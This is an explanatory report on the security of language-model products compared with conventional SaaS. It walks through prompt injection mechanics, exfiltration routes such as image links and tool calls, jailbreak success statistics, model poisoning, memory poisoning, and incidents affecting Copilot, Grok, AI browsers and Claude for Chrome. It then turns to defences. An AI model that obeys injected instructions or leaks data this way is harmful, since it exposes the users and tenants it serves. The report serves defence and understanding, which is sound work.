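# Security risks of products built on language models, compared with conventional SaaS

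## How SaaS is secured and what a language model changes

Software as a service (SaaS) is software that its vendor runs and that many customers use over the internet, usually for a monthly fee. Most businesses now get at least some of their payroll, accounting or customer support this way. In the past few years many vendors have built products on large language models, systems that learn from a huge body of text to predict what comes next, and that can therefore answer questions, summarize documents and, with the right connections, operate other software. Such a product faces every attack that threatens an ordinary online service. It also faces attacks that work through the model:

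- Prompt injection: an attacker places text where the model will read it, and the model follows the text as if it were an instruction.
- Jailbreaks: a user words a request so that the model breaks its provider's rules.
- Training-data leakage: the model outputs text that it memorized in training.
- Membership inference: an attacker works out from the model's behaviour whether a given record was in the training data.
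- Model inversion: an attacker reconstructs private data from a model's outputs or internal representations.

To check a vendor's security, business buyers usually ask for a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant's report on the vendor's controls. The format is older than products built on language models, and the controls that vendors traditionally show their auditors come from conventional SaaS.

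### The conventional baseline

A company that sells customer-support software might have a shoe shop, a bank and a private clinic as customers, or tenants. When a parcel goes missing, the buyer writes to the shoe shop, the software turns the message into a ticket, and one of the shop's staff answers it. All the tenants' tickets are stored on the same servers, and much of the company's security work goes into preventing the bank's staff from seeing the clinic's tickets.

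SaaS security starts with identifying the user. A staff member logs in, normally with a password and a second proof such as a code from a phone. The server then gives the browser a long random string, which the browser attaches to each later request to identify the user. Before the server returns anything, a few lines of code look up that person's role and check whether it permits the request. For example, a trainee may be allowed to read tickets but not issue refunds.

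When tenants share servers, the software must check which tenant owns the data as well as the user's role. A clerk at the bank has a valid login and a role that permits reading tickets. If the code fetches whatever ticket number the clerk types into the address bar, the clerk can read the clinic's tickets too. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out the servers that much SaaS runs on, warns that checking logins and permissions does not by itself isolate tenants from one another. AWS's *Tenant isolation* describes explicit mechanisms that block any attempt to reach another tenant's resources, even on shared infrastructure, and its *SaaS Tenant Isolation Strategies* (2024) covers the common ways of building them. A vendor can give each tenant its own database. A cheaper option is to keep all tenants' data in one table, mark every row with its owner, and add the condition "owner equals current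 tenant" to every query, ideally inside the database so that no programmer can forget it.

Encryption protects data on its way to the browser and on the disk, so someone who intercepts traffic or steals a backup can't read it. It doesn't protect against a request that the application accepts, because the application decrypts the data to answer it. Logs record who opened which ticket and when, so the company can notice a clerk who opens nine hundred in a night. Patching fixes vulnerabilities in software that the company wrote or bought, and it has to be quick because attackers can use a published fix to find the vulnerability.

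### The parts of a language-model product

The company now adds an assistant that reads incoming tickets, searches the tenant's customer records and sends email. The company fine-tuned the assistant's model (trained an existing model further) on several years of tickets from all its tenants, and it stores its help articles and the tenants' documents as embeddings.

The assistant runs on a file of weights, often many billions of numbers that training adjusted until the model predicted text well. To run the model, software feeds in some text, uses the weights to compute a probability for every possible next word fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The choice is usually random, so the same request can get different answers. The company can delete a ticket from its database with a query, but it has no comparable command to remove what the model learned from that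 ticket, because the weights aren't divided into rows. They also have no column showing which tenant the ticket came from.

A model's context is everything it reads before it answers. For one ticket, the context might include the system prompt (the company's standing instructions, such as "discuss only this customer's orders"), the ticket, three help articles and a customer record. The model receives these as one run of text with markers between the parts, and nothing in how it works forces it to treat the ticket only as data rather than as instructions to follow. Prompt injection exploits this weakness.

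The software adds help articles to the context by retrieval. Beforehand, a smaller model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a ticket arrives, the software computes its embedding, finds the nearest stored ones, and copies the matching passages into the context. The search is ordinary code, so the company can include the tenant condition as it does in a database query. If the company omits this condition, a passage from the bank's documents can appear in an answer to a patient of the clinic.

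A model becomes an agent when it can use tools. To send an email, for example, it writes a line in an agreed format that names a function and its arguments, and a program outside the model reads the line and sends the email. That program determines whose permissions apply. If it uses one powerful account for everything, the model's output can make it access any record in the system. If it uses the rights of the staff member whose ticket is open, the existing permission checks still apply.

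These connecting programs have security flaws of their own, often conventional ones. Matthews (2026) reported in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that the firm Alt Security had found dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI assistants to other systems. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced the standard in 2024. As of late November 2026, the five flaws that the firm had made public had fixes, but many of those it had disclosed privately did not.

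Filters check the requests that go into the model and the answers that come out. They are often classifiers, smaller models that score a request or an answer and block it if the score is above some threshold. Filters are separate from the model's weights, so two products can use the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes such a pair. Fable, which is for general use, has stricter safeguards on biology and cybersecurity than Mythos, which is for vetted customers. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Fable's cybersecurity classifiers and accepts that they block some harmless requests as a result.

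### Who holds which part

Companies that sell AI products differ in how much of this machinery they control. Model developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI train the weights. Other companies, including the support company, fine-tune a model that someone else trained. Many more do no training and send requests to a developer's API, the interface through which one program calls another.

| Part | Model developer | Company that fine-tunes | Company that only calls an API |
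|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Trains and holds them | Holds a copy if the developer lets anyone download the model; otherwise the provider keeps them | The provider keeps them |
| Training data | Chooses all of it | Chooses the fine-tuning data | Chooses none |
| System prompt, retrieval, embeddings, tools | Builds them for its own products | Builds them | Builds them |
| Filters | Builds them | Builds its own if it runs the model itself; otherwise adds to the provider's | Relies on the provider's and can add its own |

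A company that only calls an API cannot repair the model. If a jailbreak works, the company can add a filter or wait for the provider to fix it. None of its customer data ends up in the weights, provided that the provider does not train on its requests. But the company sends the text of every ticket to the provider, so it has one more vendor to vet. It also builds its own tools and retrieval, where a successful prompt injection does most of its damage. If the company fine-tunes a model on old tickets, it also becomes responsible for whatever they contained.

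### Where the attacks enter the support assistant

Anyone who can write to the shoe shop can put text into the assistant's context, so an attacker can attempt prompt injection without a login. A ticket with concealed instructions might lead the assistant to look up other customers and email their details to an outside address. The damage depends on which records the assistant can search and which addresses it can email. A document in the retrieval store can contain similar instructions.

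A jailbreak comes from the user the assistant is answering, and is more likely to break the provider's rules than to expose other people's data. A shopper who gets the shop's assistant to write abuse, or to explain how to make a weapon, embarrasses the shop and may cause the support company to lose its account with the provider.

Training-data leakage originates in fine-tuning. If the model memorized a home address from an old ticket, it can later include that address in an answer to any tenant. The tenant condition in the database can't prevent this, because the model doesn't query the database to produce the address.

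Membership inference reveals less but can still do harm. An attacker who already has a record, or a good guess at one, measures how the model responds to it and uses the result to judge whether the record was among the old tickets used in training. This hardly matters for the shoe shop, but for the clinic, the fact that a named person once wrote in may itself be confidential.

Embeddings are particularly vulnerable to model inversion, in which someone who copies them tries to reconstruct the original text. A company could easily mistake an embedding, a list of a thousand numbers, for something like a scrambled password and guard it less carefully than the document it came from. An attacker can also try to recover text from the model's internal states and its answers.

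### Rules in code and controls that work with some probability

Suppose the company wants the assistant to email only the customer who opened the ticket. It can write that into the system prompt, or it can have the email program compare the address with the one on the ticket and refuse to send if they differ. The check in code blocks mail to any other address, whatever the model writes. The sentence in the system prompt makes such mail less likely, by an amount the company can estimate only by testing.

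Broken permission checks are among the most common faults in web software, but an engineer can reproduce such a bug, correct the faulty line and be fairly sure that the fix works for every user. A language model that follows a planted instruction once may ignore the same text the next time. Training the model against that text makes similar attacks less likely to succeed, but does not prove that any particular one will fail.

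The company cannot enforce every rule in code, because a rule in code needs a condition that a program can check. A program can check whether the address matches the ticket, but not whether the reply misleads the customer. If an injected instruction makes the assistant send the right customer a false refund policy, the reply still passes the address check.

Because attackers can try again, a small chance of failure adds up. If one try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

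1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1%, an attacker has about a 10% chance of success in ten tries, 50% in 69, 63% in 100, and more than 99% in 500. If p is cut to a tenth, the attacker needs about ten times as many tries for the same chance of success, which is easy when a program writes the messages. Encryption also rests on probability, since an attacker might guess the key. But the chance of guessing a 128-bit key is about 1 in 3 × 10^38 per try, and it is still below 1 in 10^22 after a year of a billion guesses a second. Most model safeguards differ from encryption in that p is much larger and nobody can calculate it in advance.

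A 1% attack success rate is realistic for a good safeguard. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that an adaptive attacker who combines several known techniques succeeds against Anthropic's browser extension 1% of the time, and describes this as a meaningful risk rather than a solved problem.

Real tries are not independent, so the formula's result can be too high or too low. If an attacker has a 10% chance per try in ten situations out of a hundred and no chance in the other ninety, the average is still 1% per try. After 100 tries, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded in all ten vulnerable situations, so the overall rate levels off near 10%, whereas the formula gives 63%.

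Measured success rates flatten similarly. The security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, with strong prompt injections. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that they succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each try had independently had a 4.7% chance, the rates would have been 38% for ten and 99% for 100. Results for its successor, Opus 4.6, depended heavily on the setting. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's figures, reports that all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, it was 57.1% by the 200th. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance, an attacker would have been almost certain to succeed within 40. A single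 percentage for the model is therefore a poor guide to the support assistant's risk, because the developer has not tested the assistant's tools and inputs.

Statisticians handle the variation by treating p as unknown. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives each harmful request its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Averaged over that distribution, the share of requests that have not yet produced a harmful answer after n tries shrinks roughly as a power of n, far more slowly than the exponential decline in the simple formula. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) fits a log-normal curve instead and finds that success does not follow a clean power law. The choice of curve affects predictions for a thousand tries based on a test of a hundred.

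Other dependences between attempts help the attacker. Attackers learn from failed attempts, so their fiftieth may be much better than their first. Since every tenant's assistant runs on the same weights, a wording that works against the shoe shop also has a good chance of working against the bank. Defenders can lock out a sender after a few suspicious messages, but this gives little protection when anyone can open a new email address.

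An attacker who learns nothing between attempts can still gain by repeating a request word for word, because the model's answer is partly random. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), this appeared to succeed for 100% of the attacker's goals when testers only checked for refusal phrases. The rate was 50% when another model, Qwen3, graded the answers, and about 42% in an informal review by hand. The result depends heavily on how testers count successes, but even the lowest figure shows that one refusal is weak evidence that the model will refuse the same request again.

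The same caution applies to a long run of failed attacks. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) discussed an email-reading assistant, built on Opus 4.6, that withstood about 6,000 attacks. Its prompt forbade it to reveal credentials or run code on instructions from an email. Willison took this as a sign that developers' training against injection is working, but still advised against any deployment in which one successful attack could do irreversible damage. This advice is reasonable because, even if the attempts were independent, 6,000 straight failures would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a success rate of 1 in 2,000. The failures also provide no evidence about methods that those attackers did not think of.

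### Ordinary breaches at AI companies

The older SaaS risks remain. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. They went in through third-party software, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). Cathedral's account, as reported in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), is that the agents worked under Anthropic's own programme for outside researchers and exploited flaws in tools for administration, sales, HR and IT. They reached salary and job-offer details, meeting transcripts, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Cathedral argued in its draft report that weaknesses in everyday business software are enough to endanger the infrastructure of the most advanced organizations.

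Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but disputed its severity. A spokesperson said that Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of systems and that the company had no evidence of anyone else exploiting the flaws, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*. A Chinese retelling of the *Washington Post* report that broke the story, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), gives more of Anthropic's side. According to this account, Cathedral spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success before it turned to the commercial tools. The systems it entered held some business contact details of customers and partners and basic user account records, but no messages to the models, replies, AI system code or weights. Anthropic's monitoring flagged part of the activity before Cathedral reported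 it, and the company cut off access the same day. It then disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed a fix.

Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, not fully following the programme's rules, and not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible. Both companies had a financial interest, since Cathedral sells AI security tools and Anthropic was weeks away from its stock-market listing. But they agree on the attack path and broadly on what it gave access to. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the *Post*'s invitation and judged the problems significant. He said the risk from connected third-party applications was general and hard to manage, but that Anthropic could have managed it better.

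Cathedral's agents found holes in conventional software and did not need to inject a prompt into Claude or jailbreak it. Conventional defences apply to such holes: vetting suppliers, limiting what each connected application can reach, patching and monitoring. In an even more ordinary case in April 2026, Anthropic began to investigate a report that outsiders had used Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from general release, through a system reserved for its vendors. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*, citing Bloomberg, describes the outsiders as a small group from a private online forum, one of whom already had access through a job at an Anthropic contractor.

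## How prompt injection works

Prompt injection doesn't require flaws in ordinary software like those Cathedral's agents used to enter Anthropic's systems. A stranger's ticket can make the support assistant email out another customer's address even when every program around the assistant does what its programmers intended.

### From a ticket to a sent email

A successful attack on the support assistant goes through five steps:

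1. A program assembles the context, including a list of the available tools. The support company wrote the system prompt, and a stranger wrote the ticket.
2. The model predicts the next token, or word fragment, from the whole context. Every token in the context feeds into that one calculation, whoever wrote it.
3. Suppose that the ticket, below a complaint about a late parcel, contains a sentence telling the assistant to look up other customers. That sentence can make the model more likely to write a line that calls the search tool.
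4. If the model writes the line, a program outside the model runs the search and adds the results to the context.
5. The model continues from the longer context, which now holds other customers' records as well as the stranger's sentence. If its next line calls the email tool with an outside address, the program sends the email.

The damage happens in the last two steps, in ordinary code. This code cannot determine why the model wrote a line, so it cannot distinguish a search that the system prompt called for from one that the ticket caused.

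Telling the model to ignore instructions in tickets doesn't solve this, because many of those instructions are legitimate. "Please change my delivery address" is an instruction, and the assistant is supposed to carry it out. So the model has to judge which requests the writer was entitled to make, with little evidence beyond text the writer chose. Developers train models to make this judgement, but the tests of Opus 4.5 and 4.6 showed that the results vary widely with the setting.

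### Direct and indirect injection

In direct injection, the attacker types instructions to the model. A shopper might use a shop's chat window to persuade the assistant to grant a refund that the system prompt forbids. This resembles a jailbreak, except that it targets the product developer's instructions rather than the model provider's rules.

In indirect injection, the attacker leaves text in an email, document or web page, and a model reads it later while working for someone else. The attacker doesn't need an account with the product, and the model acts with the victim's permissions. A hostile ticket is an indirect injection if the assistant processes it with the rights of the shop's staff. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling a recruiter's screening system to approve it. The UK's National Cyber Security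 Centre (NCSC) published the post, by David C, one of its technical directors, in December 2025.

Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in 2023 and demonstrated it against Bing's chat assistant and test applications built on GPT-4. The indirect form became more serious as vendors connected models to mailboxes and files, because an injected instruction could then affect more than the model's answer.

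### Why SQL injection has a cure

SQL is the language in which programs send queries to most business databases. Suppose the support company has a page where staff look up tickets by email address, and a careless programmer builds the query by pasting in whatever the user typed:

`"SELECT * FROM tickets WHERE email = '" + typed + "'"`

If a clerk types ana@example.com, the database receives:

`SELECT * FROM tickets WHERE email = 'ana@example.com'`

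The quotation marks show the database where the value starts and stops. If someone types a quotation mark, the value ends early, and the database reads the rest of what they typed as part of the query. A few more characters can add a condition that is true of every row, so the query returns every ticket in the table. Depending on the database, an attacker may also be able to change or delete data.

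A parameterised query removes the flaw. The programmer writes a placeholder where the value will go:

`SELECT * FROM tickets WHERE email = ?`

The program sends this query and the typed text to the database separately. The database parses the query first, which commits it to reading one table and keeping the rows whose email equals a given value. It then uses the typed text only as that value. A quotation mark in the text is just another character to match, so a malicious entry finds no tickets. This works for every possible input because the database never parses the typed text as SQL. A programmer can still forget to use a placeholder, but that is an error in a particular line, which another programmer can find and correct.

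Developers also write prompts as templates with a slot for the ticket, but the program fills the slot before the model receives the text. The system prompt therefore can't fix what the model will do in advance and limit the ticket to supplying values. Many APIs accept the system prompt and the user's message in separate fields, but the provider's software then joins them into one sequence of tokens. Training can teach a model to give less weight to instructions in the part marked as data, but the ticket is still part of the model's input, and even a label on every token would only be another input.

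David C argues that prompt injection may never have the kind of complete fix that SQL injection has, because the underlying technology does not distinguish instructions from data. The usual countermeasures, such as detecting suspicious text, marking data as data and training models to favour the developer's instructions, try to add that distinction. Blocking known phrases is especially weak, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

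David C bases part of his warning on the history of SQL injection. People first described the attack in the 1990s, but it peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. It took a decade of breaches to make defaults safer. David C fears that companies building generative AI into most applications will repeat this pattern. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* gives a stronger version of the warning, in which the coming breaches would probably exceed those of the SQL era. In the post itself, David C says only that a similar wave may follow.

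### The confused deputy

David C suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that a user with less authority tricks into misusing its own. Norm Hardy described the classic case in 1988. A compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software, had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output. One user entered the name of the system's billing file, which ordinary users had no right to change, and the compiler overwrote it.

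The compiler had two sets of permissions, its own and the user's, and didn't track which one applied to which file. A programmer can fix that by making the compiler use the user's permissions for any file the user names. The support company can do the same with conventional code. A refund program that runs under a powerful account can check the requester's rights before it pays out.

When a language model calls a tool, the program often can't determine whose text caused the call. The staff member's request, the system prompt and the stranger's ticket all contributed to the refund call, and the call doesn't record which of them was responsible. The company can, however, limit what the call is able to do. David C's post repeats a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant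 reading a stranger's email would then have only the powers the company would give a stranger.

The post says in one place that prompt injection "may" never be totally mitigated, and in another that the risk cannot be mitigated at all. The mechanism supports the weaker claim. Because the model has no built-in separation between instructions and data, nobody can guarantee that it will ignore an injected instruction, whereas a parameterised query guarantees that a database will. A well-trained model may still obey such instructions only rarely. Testing is needed to find out how often it does, and a low enough rate might be acceptable in a product that can do little harm.

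David C advises designers to assume that an attacker who gets text into the context can use any tool the model can, and to enforce limits in conventional code. He also recommends logging tool calls, including failed ones, since an attacker will probably need several tries to refine an injection. If a product can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, a language model may be the wrong technology for it.

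### What an attacker needs to steal data

An attacker can use an injected instruction to steal data only if three conditions hold, a combination Willison called the "lethal trifecta". The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) lists them: the agent can read private data, it takes in text from unvetted sources, and it can send information out. Without private data, the attacker gets nothing of value, and without untrusted text, they have no way to give the instruction. If the agent can't send information out, any records it collects stay inside the company.

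The support assistant meets all three conditions because it can search customer records, read tickets from anyone, and send email. The company could remove any one of these abilities, but that would be harder than it looks.

The check described earlier, which lets the assistant email only the address on the ticket, stops it from writing to a third party. But if the attacker opened the ticket, that address is the attacker's, and a reply containing another customer's details passes the check. So the company also has to restrict the search tool to the records of the customer who wrote in. This restriction is also ordinary code, and it works whatever the model writes, provided the company has verified the sender's address. Sender addresses are easy to forge, although a forger who can't read the real customer's mailbox won't see the reply.

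Email is only one of the routes. If the assistant drafts answers for staff to approve, a draft can contain a link to an image on an outside server. The clerk's browser fetches the image automatically, and the web address it requests can carry whatever text the model put in it. Willison, in *The Summer of Johann*, calls this the classic method and adds that any tool that can make a web request can serve the same purpose. A list of approved sites helps only if attackers can't host anything on them, which rules out many large cloud domains. In a July 2026 demonstration listed in Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026), Anthropic's Claude leaked details from its stored memories one letter at a time through the links it chose to follow.

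Untrusted text is just as hard to keep out. The company might build a second assistant for managers that reads only the customer database, not tickets. But customers filled in some of the database's fields themselves, such as delivery notes, and any of those can hold an instruction.

The three conditions apply to data theft. A product with no way to send data out can still suffer an injection that makes the assistant issue a refund, delete a record or give a customer false information.

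### Leaks from Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that searches a company's email, chats and files to answer employees' questions. Anyone can email an employee, so in normal use the assistant processes untrusted text alongside private data.

In 2025 researchers at Aim Labs demonstrated an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that they named EchoLeak. They sent an email containing instructions for Copilot, disguised as a normal message. The victim didn't have to click on anything or even read the email, according to UNU's *The Silent Threat Lurking in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. When Copilot drew on the email, it combined text from outside the company with internal data in the same context, then sent some of that data to the attacker's server. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and according to techyes' *Security researchers found a zero click vulnerability in microsoft 365 copilot*,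 nobody had exploited it outside research.

The fix closed one particular path. On December 3, 2026, the same team, now at Cato AI Labs, published three more attacks, which it called ReLeak. Each again starts with an unopened email, which Copilot retrieves when the employee asks it a legitimate question. The attacks are "zero-click" in that the employee does nothing unusual. The data gets out through an image address in one attack, a link in a saved file in another, and code that Copilot runs in the third. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) notes that Microsoft had documented a block on outbound traffic from the environment where that code runs, but that the block did not hold.

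Microsoft patched the three paths between September 17 and November 15, before Cato published. The "hackers" in the headline of Fadilpašić (2026), *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, were Cato's researchers, who know of no real attacks. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as saying that "too little progress has been made" since their earlier finding. Cato sells security products, but the events partly support its judgement. Microsoft could close each exit once it knew of it, but email from strangers kept reaching the same context as confidential files.

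Two other Copilot leaks, both found by the security firm Varonis, began with a link rather than an email. In SearchLeak, disclosed in June 2026, the link led to a genuine microsoft.com address and contained a search request, which Copilot's enterprise search treated as if the employee had typed it. The Next Web reports that one click could have exposed emails, calendar entries and indexed files, and that Microsoft rated the flaw critical. eSecurity Planet's *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* notes that Copilot works with the user's existing permissions, so an attacker could reach anything the victim was allowed to see. Access controls between employees worked correctly but did not prevent this.

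The second, CoSnitch, followed in August. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), the finder's own account, says the attack affected Copilot Personal, the consumer product. Breached.Company (2026) also says that enterprise versions were not affected, but Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) places that week's Copilot attack in Microsoft 365 Copilot for enterprise. One click on a prepared link made Copilot run the attacker's prompt as soon as the page loaded, with access to any Gmail, Google Drive and Calendar accounts the victim had connected. In the demonstration Techzine described, Copilot could search the mailbox for passwords and send what it found to an outside server. Varonis told Microsoft in late 2025. Microsoft took initial measures in February and released broader fixes on August 18. Breached.Company found no evidence that anyone had exploited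 the flaw.

Both link attacks exploited a kind of flaw that a conventional programmer would recognise. For years, websites have had to stop outside links from submitting forms on a logged-in user's behalf. Copilot needed the same protection for prompts, and Microsoft can provide it in code by requiring the user to confirm a prompt before it runs. No comparable confirmation exists for email, because customers buy the assistant to read their email.

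### Web pages as a way in

Rony Utevsky of the security firm Adversa got xAI's assistant Grok to leak user data by preparing a web page containing encrypted instructions. Safety filters missed the instructions because, as SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) explains, they usually scan incoming text without decrypting it. When a user asked for a summary of the page, Grok decrypted the instructions itself. According to Gridinsoft's *Grok Cryptographic Context Injection Could Leak Chat History*, it then treated the decrypted text as trusted output from its own tools and opened an external URL containing the user's name, rough location, subscription tier and prompts from that conversation.

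The text moved from a stranger's page into material that Grok treated as its own work. A product can't catch this attack if it labels text only on arrival, because the dangerous version doesn't exist until the model has processed the text. Adversa demonstrated the attack under controlled conditions, and there is no sign of a mass breach. But xAI had known about the attack since June 3, and Adversa could still reproduce the leak on August 19. xAI had not publicly confirmed any fix by then.

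AI browsers widen the problem because their agents can read pages, open tabs and fill in forms on sites where the user is logged in. Ordinary browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which stops a page on one site from reading another site's data. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) analyses each of the agent's tools as a transfer of data between zones with different levels of trust. An agent that reads a hostile page and then opens the user's mailbox lets the page influence what the agent does there, despite the separation the browser would otherwise enforce.

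At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Zenity Labs demonstrated such takeovers on AI browsers from five companies, which the OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026) names as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity. Notebookcheck reports that an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post was enough, and that Zenity had first shown the flaw on Perplexity's browser in March. The same method worked on products built on different models, which suggests that the weakness comes from the design they share.

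### Four demonstrations in July 2026

In about ten days in July 2026, four research teams published findings on agent security. Only one of the four is a plain case of prompt injection, although The Next Web treats them all as one flaw and Adversa AI's digest says the way in was always "content the agent read".

Some assistants keep notes between conversations, such as a user's contacts and habits, and prompt injection can add an attacker's instructions to those notes. Researchers connected a test inbox to one such assistant and emailed it from an account they controlled. The emails passed the spam filter, and in more than half of cases the assistant saved the attacker's instructions to its long-term memory without warning the user. A normal injection ends with the conversation, but a saved instruction affects later conversations until someone finds and deletes it. The attack was a demonstration,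 and The Next Web reports no vendor response. The United Nations University's account of CoSnitch describes a similar attack, in which hidden text on a web page could plant instructions in Copilot's memory that survived a password change.

The firm Manifold Security found a different weakness, in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. The extension can start any of nine prepared tasks when the user clicks a button on Anthropic's site, including three that read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the extension didn't check whether a person had made the click, so another extension with access to that site could fake one. The user still has to approve the task in the default mode, but it runs silently if approvals are switched off.

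Manifold classifies this as indirect prompt injection, but the label fits poorly. The attacker writes no text for the model to read, because Anthropic wrote all nine prompts, and the flaw works with any Claude model. It is closer to Hardy's compiler, a program with real authority that acts for the wrong caller. Manifold says one added line of code would reject forged clicks. It reported the flaw on May 21. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day and then closed it, saying an earlier report already covered the underlying problem. The Hacker News unpacked the version current in mid-July and found the flaw still there. A vendor can therefore be slow to fix even a conventional bug that has a complete fix.

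In the third case, Katie Paxton-Fear and two colleagues at the security company Semgrep poisoned a freely downloadable model. They trained it on ten tainted examples, in about an hour and for less than £75, and it then wrote code with a hidden security hole. This attack changes the weights, so keeping all untrusted text out of the context would not prevent it. There was no vendor to issue a patch, and the team worries that a buyer can't inspect a set of weights the way they can inspect a program.

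The fourth team, at PromptArmor, tracked 2,517 connectors, the add-ons that link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail and Slack, and found that 931 changed within six weeks. Vendors added 1,686 tools to connectors that were already in use. The Dropbox connector grew from eight tools to 24, and the number that could destroy data rose from zero to four. Such updates can change which of the three conditions an agent meets. A company might approve an agent that has no way to send data out and find a month later that an update has added one.

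Other findings from that month show that injections can lead to more than theft. Researchers at Intezer hid tiny text on a web page that caused Kiro, Amazon's programming assistant, to rewrite its own settings and start a program the attacker controlled. Amazon fixed the flaw. Zenity found that a single link could create an agent inside a victim's ChatGPT account, with the victim's access to email, cloud storage and Slack. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* reports that the agent could keep working long after the click, and that OpenAI has since fixed the flaw. Adversa AI's digest adds that the agent had approvals switched off and checked the attacker's inbox for orders every five minutes.

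### What criminals are doing

Researchers carried out all the attacks described so far, and for several of them the finder or vendor knows of no criminal use. Such use could have gone unnoticed, however, because when an injection works through an assistant with the victim's own permissions, the logs record the assistant opening the victim's files, which looks much like normal use.

Criminals are at least interested in prompt injection. In July 2026 the security company Proofpoint reported that sellers on closed forums were developing and advertising tools for indirect injection. Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, says that discussion there had moved beyond theory and that sellers were offering subscriptions. These advertisements don't prove that the tools work or that anyone has bought them. ThreatCluster's *Cybercriminals Exploit Adversarial Prompt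 Injection Techniques Against AI Defenses* (2026) describes adoption as early and says that criminals still mainly target people.

The security company Forcepoint found hidden instructions for AI assistants on live websites, according to Hackread's *Hackers Use Hidden Website Instructions in New Attacks on AI Assistants*. OffSeq's *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* reports that the instructions were meant to make unauthorised payments, run commands on a user's computer, suppress content, divert traffic and leak sensitive information. Some were written to look like part of a system prompt. Several sites used the same templates, which suggests that attackers are sharing tools rather than experimenting separately. These findings show that attackers are attempting prompt injection, but not how many assistants have followed the instructions or what losses have resulted.

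In early June 2026, attackers did actual harm through a product much like the support assistant when they tricked Meta's AI support into giving them access to some of Instagram's largest accounts, according to Creative Collaboration's *This Copilot vulnerability could expose emails, 2FA codes, and other sensitive data* (2026). Criminals have long tricked human support staff into the same mistake. A company can guard against both by having code check proof of ownership before any support agent, human or AI, can hand over an account.

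## Defences against prompt injection and how well they hold

To defend its assistant against prompt injection, a company can try to stop the model from following an attacker's instructions, which makes attacks less likely to succeed. It can also limit what happens if the model follows them anyway. These limits can rule out some attacks completely, but they also prevent the assistant from doing some of the things customers wanted it to do.

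### Making the model resist

The easiest defences to add change only the prompt. With spotlighting, a program puts markers around untrusted text, such as the ticket, and the developer tells the model in the system prompt not to follow instructions between the markers. With prompt sandwiching, the program repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.

Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by where they come from, with the system prompt first, the user's message second and text returned by tools last. Two research methods, StruQ and Meta SecAlign, use examples that contain injections to teach a model to carry on with the original task.

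Classifiers such as PIGuard and Protect AI's detector are small models that score text for signs of injection before the main model reads it. The support company could use one to score each sentence of a ticket and delete any that score above a threshold. MELON checks the agent's behaviour instead. It runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless one to summarize what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the untrusted text.

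Many of these defences do well on tests with fixed attacks. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, gives an agent simulated office, banking and travel tasks and plants ready-made injections in the data its tools return. Those injections succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign.

### Attackers who adapt

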